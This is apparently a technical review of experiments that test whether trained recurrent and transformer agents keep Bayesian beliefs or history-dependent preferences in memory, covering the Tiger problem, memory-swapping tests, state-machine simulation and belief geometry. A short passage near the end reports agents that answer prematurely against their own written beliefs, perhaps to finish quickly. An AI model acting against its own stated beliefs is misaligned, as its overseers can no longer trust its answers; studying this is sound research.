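An agent that gathers information for a purpose should respond to the penalty for gathering it and to how reliable it is. The Tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to explain POMDPs, is a convenient test of this. The agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure worth 10 points and the other a tiger that makes it lose 100. Before opening a door, the agent can listen as often as it likes. Each time, it loses 1 point and hears the tiger on the correct side with some fixed probability.

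If p is the agent's belief that a door hides the treasure, opening that door is worth

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

which is positive only when p exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. When listening is 80% accurate, one signal gives p = 0.8 and a value of −12, while two agreeing signals give 0.94 and a value of 3.5. At 70% accuracy, two agreeing signals give only 0.84 and a value of −7.1, and it takes three to reach 0.93 and a value of 2.0.

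Even when opening a door has positive value, the agent may do better to get another signal first, which lowers its reward by only 1 and might keep it from opening the tiger's door. The next table gives the best policy for a single game that ends when the agent opens a door, without discounting and with no option to walk away. Opposite signals cancel, so the policy depends on the lead, which is how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other.

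| Cost of listening once | Best lead at 80% accuracy | Best lead at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

An agent that infers and knows the accuracy should change its behaviour to match this table as the experimenter changes the settings. An agent that wants to perform a fixed ritual, such as listening until one side leads by three, will do the same thing in every setting. That behaviour is optimal in two of the six settings, so testing only one of those would not distinguish the two agents. A ritual of listening exactly three times can be detected more quickly. After "left, right, left", the ritual agent opens a door, whereas a belief tracker at 80% accuracy has a belief of only 0.8 and keeps listening.

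The best lead also depends on the rest of the task. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, listening is 85% accurate, the game restarts after each door, and later rewards count for less, so the best policy is to wait for a lead of two. If the game ends after one door, waiting for a lead of three earns more on average (5.2, against 4.0 for a lead of two), because the extra listening doesn't delay the next treasure. Comparing an agent with the optimum therefore requires solving the exact task it trained on.

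A belief tracker can also fail the test because it has no information that the accuracy has changed. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the agent can carry out its best policy without storing a probability. It only needs to keep track of its position in a small diagram, where each position has an action and each signal determines the next position. For the 85% problem, the diagram just counts the lead up to two. At 65% accuracy, it needs more positions. A network trained only at 85% may have learned only the smaller counter, in which case it will keep opening doors at a lead of two when the signals become less accurate. It will look like a ritualist even though it only lacks a way to adjust to the new accuracy.

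The fair test is therefore to train an agent on many signal accuracies, showing it which one applies each time, and then test it on an accuracy it hasn't met. If the agent weren't shown the accuracy, it would have to estimate it from how often signals agree. This would take many signals, because two signals about the same tiger agree 68% of the time at 80% accuracy and 58% of the time at 70%.

Varying a single setting can leave beliefs and preferences confounded. With 80% accuracy and a penalty of 1 for each listen, an agent that gets 0.5 of enjoyment from each listen will wait for a lead of four before opening a door. An agent that doesn't enjoy listening but thinks the signals are only 70% accurate will also wait for a lead of four. The agents behave differently if the penalty falls to 0.5. Listening then carries no net penalty for the first agent, so it keeps listening well past a lead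 of five, while the second opens a door at five.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a general version of this argument. As in the two-environment result that Rawat and Rust cite, an observer who can choose the transition rules needs only a few environments to recover the reward, except for its scale and an added constant. However, no number of environments can rule out that the agent finds everything equally rewarding, because that is consistent with any behavior. Amin and Singh also assume that the agent sees the state and knows how its environment works. In the Tiger problem, the agent's knowledge is part of the question, so the experimenter has to establish it separately.

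Varying prices doesn't always distinguish between explanations of someone's choices, however many prices are tried. *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability* (Crawford and Polisson, 2013) compares two explanations of why a person's purchases on different days are linked. Under habit formation, their enjoyment of today's coffee depends on how much they drank yesterday, while under anticipation it depends on how much they will drink tomorrow. Crawford and Polisson prove that any finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases that fits one explanation also fits the other.

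The reason is that people in these models maximise a total over all days. A term that links Monday's coffee with Tuesday's can count towards Tuesday's enjoyment, as habit, or towards Monday's, as anticipation. If u(today, yesterday) is the habit account's daily utility and β is the discount factor, the anticipation account can use

v(today, tomorrow) = β u(tomorrow, today)

The two totals then contain the same terms, except at the ends of the record, where they involve purchases that nobody observed.

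Neither account involves inference, since Crawford and Polisson assume perfect foresight. Both are preferences that depend on more than one period, and the example shows that two such preferences can be as hard to tell apart as a preference and a belief. Extra assumptions can distinguish them, for example about the shape of the utility function or about what happened before the record began. With a trained network, the experimenter can supply some of this missing information by resetting the memory, so that the agent's history has a known start.

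### Exchanging memories

In the fourth test, the experimenter runs one copy of the agent through "win, loss" and another through "loss, win" on an arm with a fixed win probability, then swaps the two copies' memory states. If the agent tracks beliefs, the swap should not change what either copy does. If it prefers arms that won recently, the preference should move with the memory, so the copy that experienced "win, loss" should now act as though its last pull had won.

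For a recurrent network, exchanging the entire memory state between two copies adds little to the first test. The network's future behaviour depends only on its memory state and later inputs, so each copy then behaves as the other would have, given the same inputs. The exchange does confirm that memory causes any difference in behaviour, which is useful when the past has also left traces in the environment. For instance, if an agent that saw a left cue stands closer to the left wall, its position could guide its turn without memory.

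Exchanging only part of the memory is more informative. Suppose the memory consists of two numbers, the lead of wins over losses and the last result. A belief tracker may store the last result without using it, so replacing only that number will not change its choices, whatever the lead. The same replacement will change the choices of an agent that likes recent winners. In a real network with hundreds of numbers, the experimenter can exchange different groups of them to find which ones affect behaviour.

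A partial exchange can create a memory that no history would produce. After two wins, the lead is 2 and the last result is a win. Changing only the last result gives a lead of 2 with a loss at the end, which can't happen in two pulls. Nothing in training determined how the network should respond to that memory, so a strange response is weak evidence about its goals. A lack of response can also mislead if the network stores the same information elsewhere or uses it only later. The experimenter should follow both copies through many further wins and losses, not just to the next choice.

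A belief tracker needs to know the order of the results on the switching arm, so exchanging that part of its memory should change its choices. But even a clean result shows only that the agent uses the information, not why. Showing the agent where the goal is can help to find the reason. Suppose an experimenter takes a T-maze agent trained with a reliable cue and, just before the junction, replaces its memory of a right cue with a memory of a left cue. A belief tracker and a cue matcher will both turn left. If the experimenter repeats the exchange with the goal visible on the right, the cue matcher still turns left, but the belief tracker turns right because it can see the goal and no longer needs the memory.

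### Finding the missing experiment

Murjani and Patel prove that even a large collection of ordinary records may not substitute for these tests. They imagine a freight planner who stops using a route for one period after each late delivery. One theory is that delays persist into the next period, and another is that they don't. The planner's records contain no shipment sent just after a late delivery, so both theories fit them equally well, however long the records grow. Even a single shipment sent right after a delay would provide evidence about which theory is correct.

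The proof uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data. If the models assign the same probability to every history that a policy can produce, the ratio is always 1 and the odds never change. This can happen even if the policy visits every state. For example, the agent that always waits in Murjani and Patel's T-maze reaches both of the states in which one of the models stores a cue, but the odds between the models don't change.

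One run changes this, because if the agent runs after seeing "left", then seeing "right" rules out the model with memory of the cue, and seeing "left" again doubles the odds in favour of that model.

Murjani and Patel's algorithm searches for such experiments, beginning with the two models' pair of starting states. It compares the observations the models predict for every action the policy might take. If the predictions differ, it reports the pair and the action, which together define the experiment. If they agree, it does the same for each pair of states that could come next. If it runs out of new pairs without finding a difference, the policy can never separate the models, and the experimenter must allow other actions and search again. The algorithm checks the pairs nearest the start first, so it finds the shortest experiment. It checked about a million pairs in less than five seconds.

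A method that plans only one step ahead can miss an experiment that separates the models. In one test environment, a bandit with a hidden code, the models differ only after the agent pulls two particular arms in order. Neither pull is informative alone, so a method that chose the most informative next action failed to find the experiment. Random exploration works when the experiment is short, and it did as well as a designed experiment in the four small environments tested. In corridors where the agent had to walk to the far end before testing anything, random exploration's chance of success roughly halved with each extra step.

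These results concern models of environments. Murjani and Patel don't extend them to agents, but doing so is fairly natural. The experimenter's inputs take the place of actions, and the agent's choices take the place of observations. The two models then become two descriptions of the agent. In one, for example, the agent follows the majority of several 80% cues and tosses a coin when they are tied, while in the other it follows the first cue.

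If the experimenter shows only one cue, the first-cue agent and the majority agent always make the same turn, so no number of episodes will shift the odds between them. When the search can use a second cue, it reaches the pair of states that follows "left, right", where the first-cue agent always turns left and the majority agent turns left half the time. If the majority agent instead broke ties in favour of the first cue, the search would continue to "left, right, right", where the first-cue agent turns left and the majority agent turns right.

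The experimenter has to estimate these frequencies, which introduces sampling error. Murjani and Patel show that the comparison remains reliable if the error is less than a quarter of the smallest real difference between the models. For the coin-tossing agent that difference is 0.5, so the comparison is reliable if the error is below 0.125.

A larger limitation is that the algorithm compares two prespecified finite-state models, and the real agent may fit neither. For example, an agent that wants the goal but believes the first cue is 95% reliable will follow that cue after any sequence of three, so the experiment above would classify it as a first-cue matcher. Adding this agent to the candidates and searching again gives a longer experiment. After "left, right, right, right", the three right cues outweigh the first cue by 64 to 19, so this agent turns right, while the first-cue matcher still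 turns left.

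## What trained recurrent agents keep in memory

Training for reward determines how an optimal agent acts, but not how it stores the past. To find out how trained networks store it, researchers have compared their memory states with exact beliefs in tasks small enough to calculate the belief after every history.

### Translating one agent's memory into another's

Mikulik and colleagues developed the method that much of this work uses. They trained LSTM networks on 14 tasks with known Bayesian solutions to check Ortega and colleagues' theoretical result that an agent fully trained on a distribution of tasks is Bayes-optimal. Each episode lasted 20 steps. In ten of the tasks, the network only predicted the next observation, such as the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits. They repeated the training ten times for each task, from different random starting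 weights.

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian agents. For the prediction tasks, the researchers measured how far the networks' predicted probabilities were from the Bayesian agents' using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over the 20 steps. On the coin task with a uniform prior, the total fell from 3.178 before training to 0.006 after. A network that predicted about 51% at every step when the right answer was 50% would have a similar total. On the bandit with uniform priors, the difference in reward between the network and the Bayesian agent fell from 0.109 to 0.005.

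Similar behaviour doesn't imply similar memory, so Mikulik and colleagues also used a test from theoretical computer science called state-machine simulation. A network with fixed weights is a state machine, because its memory state and the next input together determine its output and its next memory state. The Bayesian agent is a state machine too, and for the coin its states are the counts of heads and tails. Machine M simulates machine N if some function φ translates each state of N into a state of M in a way that meets two conditions:

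- Transitions: if an input takes N from state s to state s', the same input takes M from φ(s) to φ(s').
- Outputs: given the same input, N in state s and M in state φ(s) produce the same output.

The two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

Suppose one machine counts heads and tails, while another stores the full sequence of tosses and makes the same predictions from it. The counting machine can simulate the sequence machine, since we can translate each sequence into its counts. But the sequence machine can't simulate the counting machine. We have to translate "two heads in two tosses" as heads-heads, and we might translate "one head in two tosses" as heads-tails. A tail after the first or a head after the second puts the counting machine in the same state, "two heads in three tosses". But those tosses put the sequence machine in two different states, heads-heads-tails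 and heads-tails-heads, and we can't translate one state into both. When only one machine can simulate the other, the one that can't is storing something extra.

Real memory states are lists of numbers that never match exactly, so Mikulik and colleagues trained a separate neural network to do the translating. Their state dissimilarity is the average squared error of the translated states. Their output dissimilarity measures how much the output changes when it is computed from the translated state instead of the original. The memory state had 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandit tasks. Before translating it, they reduced it to the two to four directions in which it varied most, which is as many numbers as the exact Bayesian summary needs.

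| Task (uniform prior) | Output dissimilarity, network's states translated into Bayesian ones | Output dissimilarity, Bayesian states translated into the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Coin prediction | 0.0006 | 0.030 |
| Two-armed bandit | 0.002 | 0.104 |

The Bayesian agent simulated the network well, but the network was worse at simulating the Bayesian agent. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks' memories are sufficient but not minimal. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the Bayesian agent in the same state but may put the network in different states, and nothing in training encourages the network to merge them.

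The 0.104 for the bandit is almost as large as the untrained network's shortfall in reward, but it doesn't mean that the trained network's choices depend on the order of its wins and losses. If three sequences lead to the same Bayesian state, a translator that minimises squared error will return the average of the three memory states, and the network may never be in that average state when it runs normally. The researchers also kept only a few directions of the memory and filled in the rest with its average value. The network was therefore choosing actions based on memory states that perhaps no history would produce.

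Two reviewers of Mikulik and colleagues' paper raised further doubts in the conference's published reviews. One couldn't tell whether the structural match came from the trained agents or from the flexible network that did the translating. The other noted that the researchers had tested the agents only on the kinds of task used in training. This reviewer suspected that the differences in memory reflected accidental patterns in the training data, which could change the agents' behaviour on new tasks.

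### Reading beliefs from untrained networks

The worry about the translator is justified, because it can extract beliefs even from an untrained network. On the bandit with uniform priors, the state dissimilarity from network to Bayesian agent was 0.036 before training and 0.023 after. On a bandit whose arms had different priors, it was lower before training (0.028) than after (0.040).

A memory with a single number shows how this can happen. Let the update be

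m_t = 0.1 m_{t−1} + x_t

where x is 1 for a win and 2 for a loss, and m starts at 0. "Win, loss" gives 2.1 and "loss, win" gives 1.2. Every history gets its own number, and its digits list the results in reverse order. A decoder that counts the ones and twos can calculate the exact belief, but then the decoder is doing the inference. A large random network does something similar, less tidily, because each input leaves a trace that later inputs change but don't immediately erase. Mikulik and colleagues call this a "reservoir effect", after a technique that uses a fixed random network as memory and trains only the final readout.

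The output dissimilarity does distinguish trained from untrained networks. In the same direction on the uniform bandit, it fell from 0.114 before training to 0.002 after. But the behavioural measure, difference in reward, fell by nearly as much, from 0.109 to 0.005. For bandits, a low output dissimilarity in this direction therefore adds little to the finding that the trained agents play well.

In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) studied the problem in networks that only predict value, the expected discounted sum of future rewards. They based their tasks on experiments with mice, in which an odour comes 1.2 to 2.8 seconds before a drop of liquid. In Task 1 the liquid always arrives. In Task 2 it doesn't arrive in 10% of trials, so the longer the wait, the more likely it is that no reward will come. The exact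 belief is a distribution over 25 hidden states, which specify whether the animal is waiting for a reward or for the next odour, and how long it has waited.

The researchers trained 12 networks of 50 units on each task. They then looked for the weighted sums of each network's activity that best matched the exact belief, and tested these sums on new trials.

| Share of the variation in beliefs explained | Before training | After training |
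|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 38% | 61% |
| Task 2 | 41% | 67% |

Training made the networks' memories more belief-like, even though their only target was a single number, the value. But the belief wasn't necessary for predicting value, since networks with just two units did so accurately while storing much less information about it. Hennig and colleagues also tested networks whose recurrent part stayed random, training only the weights that turned its activity into a value estimate. With suitable starting weights, these networks predicted value nearly as well as fully trained ones, and the researchers could read beliefs from them too.

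The trained and random networks differed in how their memories changed over time. After an odour, a Bayesian has to keep track of the possible reward for up to 14 time steps of 0.2 seconds each. After a reward, the next odour can't come for at least 10 steps, and after that it is equally likely at every step, so there is nothing more to track. Hennig and colleagues measured how long each network's memory state took to return to its resting point after each event. Every trained network took longer after an odour than after a reward, as the belief does. The best of the random networks took about 200 steps after an odour and, on average, just as long after a reward. This test is harder for a random network to pass because it doesn't involve fitting a decoder.

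The absence of some histories from training also affected settling times. Every network trained on Task 1 took longer to settle after an odour than every network trained on Task 2. The Task 1 networks had never experienced a missing reward, so nothing in their training determined what their memory should do after the last possible reward time.

### Relevant and irrelevant facts

Lambrechts and colleagues followed the memory state throughout training, which gives another way to distinguish learned memory from a random reservoir. They trained each of five recurrent designs four times to estimate the value of each action. To compare memory with belief, they estimated the mutual information between them, which is how many bits of information each provides about the other.

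One of their environments was a T-maze with a reliable cue and a corridor of length 50. An agent that remembers everything relevant in this maze is certain of its state. An optimal agent passes through 102 states equally often, so the mutual information between its memory and the belief is at most log₂ 102, or about 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. Across all networks and stages of training, the correlation between mutual information and return was 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return. With a corridor twice as long, the correlation was 0.53.

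Five bits is more than the agent needs to choose its turn, which takes only one. Specifying which of 51 positions the agent is in takes another 5.67 bits. An agent can act without knowing its position, since it can walk until it sees the junction. But these networks had to estimate values, and a good estimate depends on how far the agent has walked. With a discount factor of 0.98, the reward of 4 is worth 4 at the junction and about 1.46 at the entrance. Lambrechts and colleagues note that estimating values generally requires a richer summary of the history than acting optimally does.

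When the cue is reliable, a cue matcher and a belief tracker would have the same mutual information for the one bit that matters for the turn, so we can't use it to tell which one the agent is. The researchers also tried a maze in which the agent sometimes moved in a random direction. This made its position uncertain but left the cue reliable, so the problem remains.

In another experiment, they added either one or four irrelevant quantities to the environment. These drifted at random and had no effect on rewards, but the agent received noisy readings of them at every step. During training, the networks' information about the maze generally rose while their information about the irrelevant quantities fell. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. Nothing would make a random reservoir favour one kind of information over the other, so these trends are better evidence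 of learned memory than decoding a belief from a trained network.

The networks still kept some information they didn't need. With four irrelevant quantities, the memory of one standard design held more information about them than about the maze, partly because there was more to know about them. In another design, the bistable recurrent cell, the amount of information about the irrelevant quantities didn't fall at all, and with four of them the network failed to reach a high return.

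The order of past wins and losses may also be harder for a network to discard than random noise. A network can discard noise by ignoring the input that carries it. But the order of results comes from the same inputs as the counts, so to discard it the network has to learn to map different sequences with the same counts to the same memory state.

### Training a network to predict

If training on reward alone does little to make a network merge such sequences, a different objective might do more. Kuo and colleagues tested this by comparing ordinary RL² agents with agents that also learned to predict the next observation and reward. In both, a recurrent layer of 256 units feeds a "bottleneck" layer of 4 to 16 numbers, and the agent chooses its action from the bottleneck alone. Reward trains every layer in RL², whereas in the predictive agent the recurrent layer and the bottleneck learn only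 from prediction, and reward trains only the part that chooses actions.

They compared the agents on six classes of task with known Bayesian solutions:

- the ordinary two-armed bandit;
- bandits whose arms switch between good and bad;
- the Tiger problem;
- a version of the Tiger problem in which the tiger moves with probability 0.1 at each step;
- the oracle bandit, whose eleventh arm reveals which arm pays best;
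- a cart that has to find a hidden goal at one end of a track.

They trained each kind of agent at least five times and used state-machine simulation to compare both layers with the exact belief. The next table gives the mean squared error, times 100, of predicting a layer's state from the exact belief. A high number means the layer's state varies in ways the belief doesn't account for.

| Task | RL² bottleneck | Predictive bottleneck | RL² recurrent layer | Predictive recurrent layer |
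|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.4 | 0.8 | 11.4 | 21.4 |
| Switching bandit (identical arms) | 2.4 | 1.1 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Tiger, 80% accuracy | 8.0 | 2.9 | 25.0 | 28.3 |
| Moving tiger, 70% accuracy | 7.1 | 2.3 | 35.4 | 20.7 |
| Oracle bandit | 51.3 | 2.3 | 53.7 | 39.3 |
| Cart with hidden goal | 30.5 | 13.2 | 36.0 | 32.8 |

Prediction made the bottleneck more compact in every task, but it didn't do the same for the recurrent layer. That layer stored a lot of surplus information in both agents, and sometimes more in the predictive agent. So an agent can choose its actions from something close to the exact belief and still keep a detailed record of its past one layer earlier.

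RL² also had a bottleneck but didn't learn a compact summary, so a bottleneck alone wasn't enough. Prediction alone wasn't always enough either. The predictive agent's training also includes a penalty for moving its summary far from its previous value. On the oracle bandit, the agent trained without this penalty did much worse in the simulation test, which replaces the agent's bottleneck with a translation of the exact belief. Its output dissimilarity was 0.59, compared with 0.03 with the penalty.

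In most of the tasks both agents earned close to the Bayes-optimal return, so the surplus information in RL²'s bottleneck had little or no effect on its reward. The exception was the oracle bandit, where RL² learned to pull the oracle first but then failed to use the answer consistently. Its bottleneck did not represent the answer well, so a failure to learn explains this behaviour better than a preference for consulting the oracle. To an observer, though, the agent would look like the ritual listener in the Tiger problem, which gathers information for its own sake.

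Kuo and colleagues also tested agents on a task they hadn't trained on, as the reviewer of the earlier work had wanted. They took agents trained on the moving tiger with 70% accurate signals and tested them at 80% without further training. The predictive agents earned an average of −15.94, close to optimal, and the RL² agents earned −25.56. The researchers attribute the difference to better memory representations. This is plausible, but RL² had already fallen short of the optimal return at 70% accuracy, so some of the difference may come from a worse initial policy. The two agents were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of surplus memory.

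### Surplus memory and free choices

These results make it risky to infer an agent's goal from what its memory contains. Extra information about the path is a sign of a history-dependent goal only if it changes what the agent does. Experimenters can check this by swapping parts of the agent's memory.

The comparisons of behaviour can't settle the matter either, because for bandits they measure only differences in reward. Mikulik and colleagues chose this measure because a bandit can have several optimal policies, so a network that chooses differently from the Bayesian agent isn't necessarily making a mistake. But the measure misses any preference that doesn't affect reward.

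In the uniform bandit, suppose the agent pulls one arm and loses, then tries the other and loses again. This happens in a quarter of episodes if the agent plays optimally. The two arms now have identical records, so either is an equally good choice for the third pull. An agent that avoids the most recent loser returns to the first arm. Another agent might repeat the second arm, and a third might choose at random. All three can earn the optimal reward, so each gets a perfect score of zero on the measure. The histories "arm 1 lost, then arm 2 lost" and "arm 2 lost, then arm 1 lost" are evidence-matched, yet the agent that avoids the most recent loser pulls arm 1 after the first and arm 2 after the second.

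A preference that does lower reward can also go unnoticed if it rarely affects the outcome. One habit considered earlier, returning to an arm that has just won, lowered expected reward by about 0.033 in one situation near the end of a bandit task. If a habit like that affected fewer than one episode in seven, it would lower average reward by less than the 0.005 gap that remained between the trained networks and the optimum.

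The prediction tasks allow a stricter comparison, because each history has only one correct prediction. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads call for the same prediction, so a network that predicted differently after them would be wrong at least once, and the error would raise the divergence even if no reward depended on it. The very low total divergence is therefore good evidence that order had little effect on the networks' predictions. But these networks only made predictions, so the strictest test was run only where a preference between actions couldn't arise.

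The studies by Kuo and colleagues have the same limitation because they also define output dissimilarity as a difference in return. The test histories narrow the comparison further. Mikulik and colleagues compared bandit agents on histories generated by the trained network, and Kuo and colleagues used histories generated by the Bayes-optimal agent, so the agents in both comparisons rarely face situations that good play avoids.

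Researchers could directly test the free choices of trained agents by feeding a network the two losses in both orders and seeing whether its choice changes. However, when two arms are exactly tied, a tiny error in the network's estimates can decide the choice, and that error might also depend on the order. Researchers would therefore also need to vary the payments, as in the earlier test with evidence-matched histories.

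### Newer designs and harder tasks

Some recent designs make uncertainty an explicit part of an agent's memory. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) builds on RWKV, a recurrent architecture that can be trained in parallel like a transformer but has a fixed-size memory. In Xiao's version, the agent chooses its actions from two summaries of this memory, one for its estimate and one for its uncertainty.

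Xiao tests a simplified model instead of a full RWKV network on a small guessing game. Each episode has a hidden label, +1 or −1, and a hidden noise level. The agent sees the label plus noise at every step and can guess the label at any time. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and each step of waiting loses 0.05. An agent could calculate the exact belief from just the number of observations and their running mean and variance.

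| Agent | Average return, training noise | Average return, stronger noise |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.909 | 0.630 |
| Ordinary recurrent summary | 0.924 | 0.643 |
| Separate estimate and uncertainty | 0.919 | 0.650 |

Under stronger noise, the explicit design's advantage over the ordinary summary is 0.007, smaller than the reported margins of error, and the results come from only three training runs. The agent without memory also did nearly as well as the others, so the game is a weak test of memory. In a further experiment, Xiao trained the agent's summaries to match the exact belief about the label, which lowered the return under stronger noise to 0.634. Xiao doesn't report how closely the basic design's summaries match the exact belief, and the part of the network named "uncertainty" may not represent uncertainty.

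Comparing an agent's memory with exact beliefs is more difficult in harder tasks. Islam and Huber (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability*, trained models to control simulated bodies from images. Their model's memory includes a random component that acts as a compact belief about the current state. They hid random patches of the images during training, which forced the model to rely more on its own predictions. With full images at test time, planning with the model gave better returns on three of the four tasks and about the same on the fourth. But they judged the model only by its returns, so we can't tell whether its memory tracked the right belief.

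Simulators can avoid this problem when there are few enough possible hidden states to list. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes tasks in which the simulator lists every possibility and calculates the exact posterior before each step. The agent writes a line listing the answers it still considers possible, such as cup 2 or cup 4 for the location of a hidden object, and only this line carries its belief from one turn to the next. The line counts as exact if it lists precisely the answers that the evidence allows, too narrow if it leaves one out, and too wide if it includes one that the evidence has ruled out. The simulator also uses the posterior to calculate the value of every action, so it can check the agent's belief and choice separately and identify an agent that has the right belief but acts against it.

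## Transformers and language models

A transformer can reread its context, so it has less need than a recurrent network to discard irrelevant information. The important question is whether its output depends on the context only through a belief. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) calls such a policy "belief-measurable" and argues that a language model choosing actions from its history does not have this property. Training could still bring a transformer close to being belief-measurable, and researchers have looked for signs of this in both the internals and the behaviour of networks.

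### Belief geometry in small transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is like a POMDP without actions or rewards. Its hidden state changes at random and emits a symbol at each step. One of the hidden Markov models they used, Mess3, has three hidden states, each with its own symbol (A, B or C). At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The new state then emits its own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

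An observer starts by assigning probability one third to each of three states. Seeing an A raises the probability of the first state to 0.85. A second A raises it to 0.97, but a B instead lowers it to 0.36 and puts the second state at 0.59. Seeing B and then A swaps these last two probabilities, because the state may have changed between the two letters. We can plot each belief as a point in a triangle with one corner per state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

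At each position, the transformer represents the sequence so far as 64 numbers, its activations. Shai and colleagues looked for a linear map from the activations a to the exact belief b:

b ≈ W a + c

They chose the matrix W and the vector c to minimise the squared error. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

A decoder can find beliefs even in an untrained recurrent network, so the controls matter. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted to 20% of the sequences also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the best map sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the regression alone did not produce the fractal.

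In Mess3, however, the probabilities of the next symbol determine the belief, so a network that stored only its next prediction would produce the same picture. Shai and colleagues' second process avoids this problem. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. If an observer knows where a group of three begins, the second bit is equally unpredictable whether the first was 0 or 1, but the observer has to remember the first bit to predict the third.

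This process has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, while distances between next-symbol predictions accounted for 31%. The researchers could recover the geometry of the beliefs only by combining activations from all the layers.

The probability of a future event is the average of its probabilities in each hidden state, weighted by the belief. It is therefore a linear function of the belief, which is a reason to look for linear maps. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) uses this argument to justify linear decoding from transformers trained on poker games. But a network doesn't have to store its belief linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task without doing so.

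They also didn't test whether the network updates its beliefs in a Bayesian way. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes a mechanism based on attention, the operation a transformer uses to draw on earlier positions.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, tested whether the representations affect predictions. They trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that react to each other. The networks stored a separate belief about each agent, which takes less space than a joint belief. If each agent has three internal states and three possible actions, separate beliefs take at most 10 numbers, while a joint belief can take 26. The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief taken from another sequence. This moved the predictions about 98% of the way to those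 of a Bayesian with the new belief, though it didn't work for every process they tried.

Transformers seem to favour such separate beliefs. According to *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), they first learn approximate beliefs with separate parts, even when the process doesn't divide neatly, and only later add the dimensions they need for accuracy.

### From predicting to acting

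All these networks are predictors, including Ehrlich and colleagues' network, which observes agents but is not an agent itself. A good predictor has to keep any difference between histories that will affect later symbols, while an agent needs to keep only the differences that affect its reward.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, studied what happens when transformers trained to predict a hidden Markov process are then trained to choose actions. The hidden state had two parts, a task variable that determined the reward and a nuisance variable that didn't. After the prediction training, the networks represented beliefs about both.

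The researchers tested the networks with twin histories, which had the same task symbols but different nuisance symbols. Twins lead to the same belief about the task variable, so they provide the same evidence about everything that affects reward. In the main design, several actions were equally correct. If swapping one twin for the other changed which correct action the network chose, the network was acting on a difference that did not affect reward.

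Whether this happened depended largely on one feature of the training. Developers sometimes penalise a model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best policy is

π(a|h) ∝ π_ref(a|h) exp(q(h,a)/β)

where π_ref is the pretrained policy and q is the expected reward. The formula multiplies the probabilities of two equally rewarded actions by the same factor, so the odds between them don't change. Suppose the pretrained network prefers the first of two correct answers by 3 to 1 after one history, and the second by 3 to 1 after its twin. The trained network will keep both preferences, whatever the value of β. Li and colleagues' networks closely followed this prediction at the penalty strengths that developers commonly use.

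A network like this would fail an evidence-matching test that covered only beliefs about reward, even though it learned its preference from predicting sequences, not from any reward for past events. The preference is also weak. With β = 0.04, an extra training reward of about 0.044 for the less favoured answer would make the two answers equally likely.

Networks trained on reward without the penalty settled on one correct answer in each class and gave it regardless of the history. Li and colleagues note that most current training recipes omit the penalty. A third group of networks learned from a demonstrator whose choices among correct answers ignored the nuisance variable. These networks' sensitivity to swapping twins fell to 15% of its original level, but the researchers could decode the part of the nuisance belief that affects the next symbol almost as well as before (98%). Finding a belief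 in a network trained to act therefore doesn't show that the network's actions depend on that belief.

The networks lost almost all nuisance information only after very long training with strong weight decay, which pushes unused weights towards zero. Even then, they kept whatever reward or next-symbol prediction required. Li and colleagues also tested recurrent networks, which must carry forward any nuisance information they will need later. Under weight decay and the penalty, these networks kept all the nuisance information that doesn't affect the next symbol, while transformers kept 64% of it.

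These were one-step decisions, so the networks never had to gather information. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* also reports on premature answers in longer tasks. In one group of tasks, most premature answers came while the agent's written list of possible answers still had several entries. In another group, between 38% and 72% came when the list was too narrow. The lists don't show why an agent would ignore its belief. It might want to finish quickly, or it might fail to connect the list to its choice.

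### Reinforcement learning in context

Transformers can also learn to solve new reinforcement learning tasks from their context. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. To make a training example, they draw a task, record some interactions with it, choose a situation and label it with the best action for that task. The network learns to predict the label from the interactions and the situation. Its weights stay fixed on a new task, where it starts with an empty record, samples an action from its prediction, adds the result to the record and repeats.

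The result is Thompson sampling, as in the imitation training that Ortega and colleagues described. The network takes each action with the probability that the action is optimal given the record. Lee and colleagues use the more general term posterior sampling, because the agent behaves as if it had drawn one task from its posterior and acted optimally for that task.

Lee and colleagues prove that DPT matches posterior sampling exactly under certain assumptions. The network must fit its training distribution perfectly. In multi-step tasks, its input must also include the states and actions so far in the current episode, so that its actions stay consistent with the same sampled task. Their experiments on multi-step tasks omitted this history, so DPT only approximates posterior sampling in those experiments.

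An ideal DPT agent's behavior therefore depends on its context only through the posterior. Because the agent samples its actions, it may still act differently on two occasions with the same belief. An experimenter would need to compare its action probabilities, rather than single choices, after histories that provide the same evidence.

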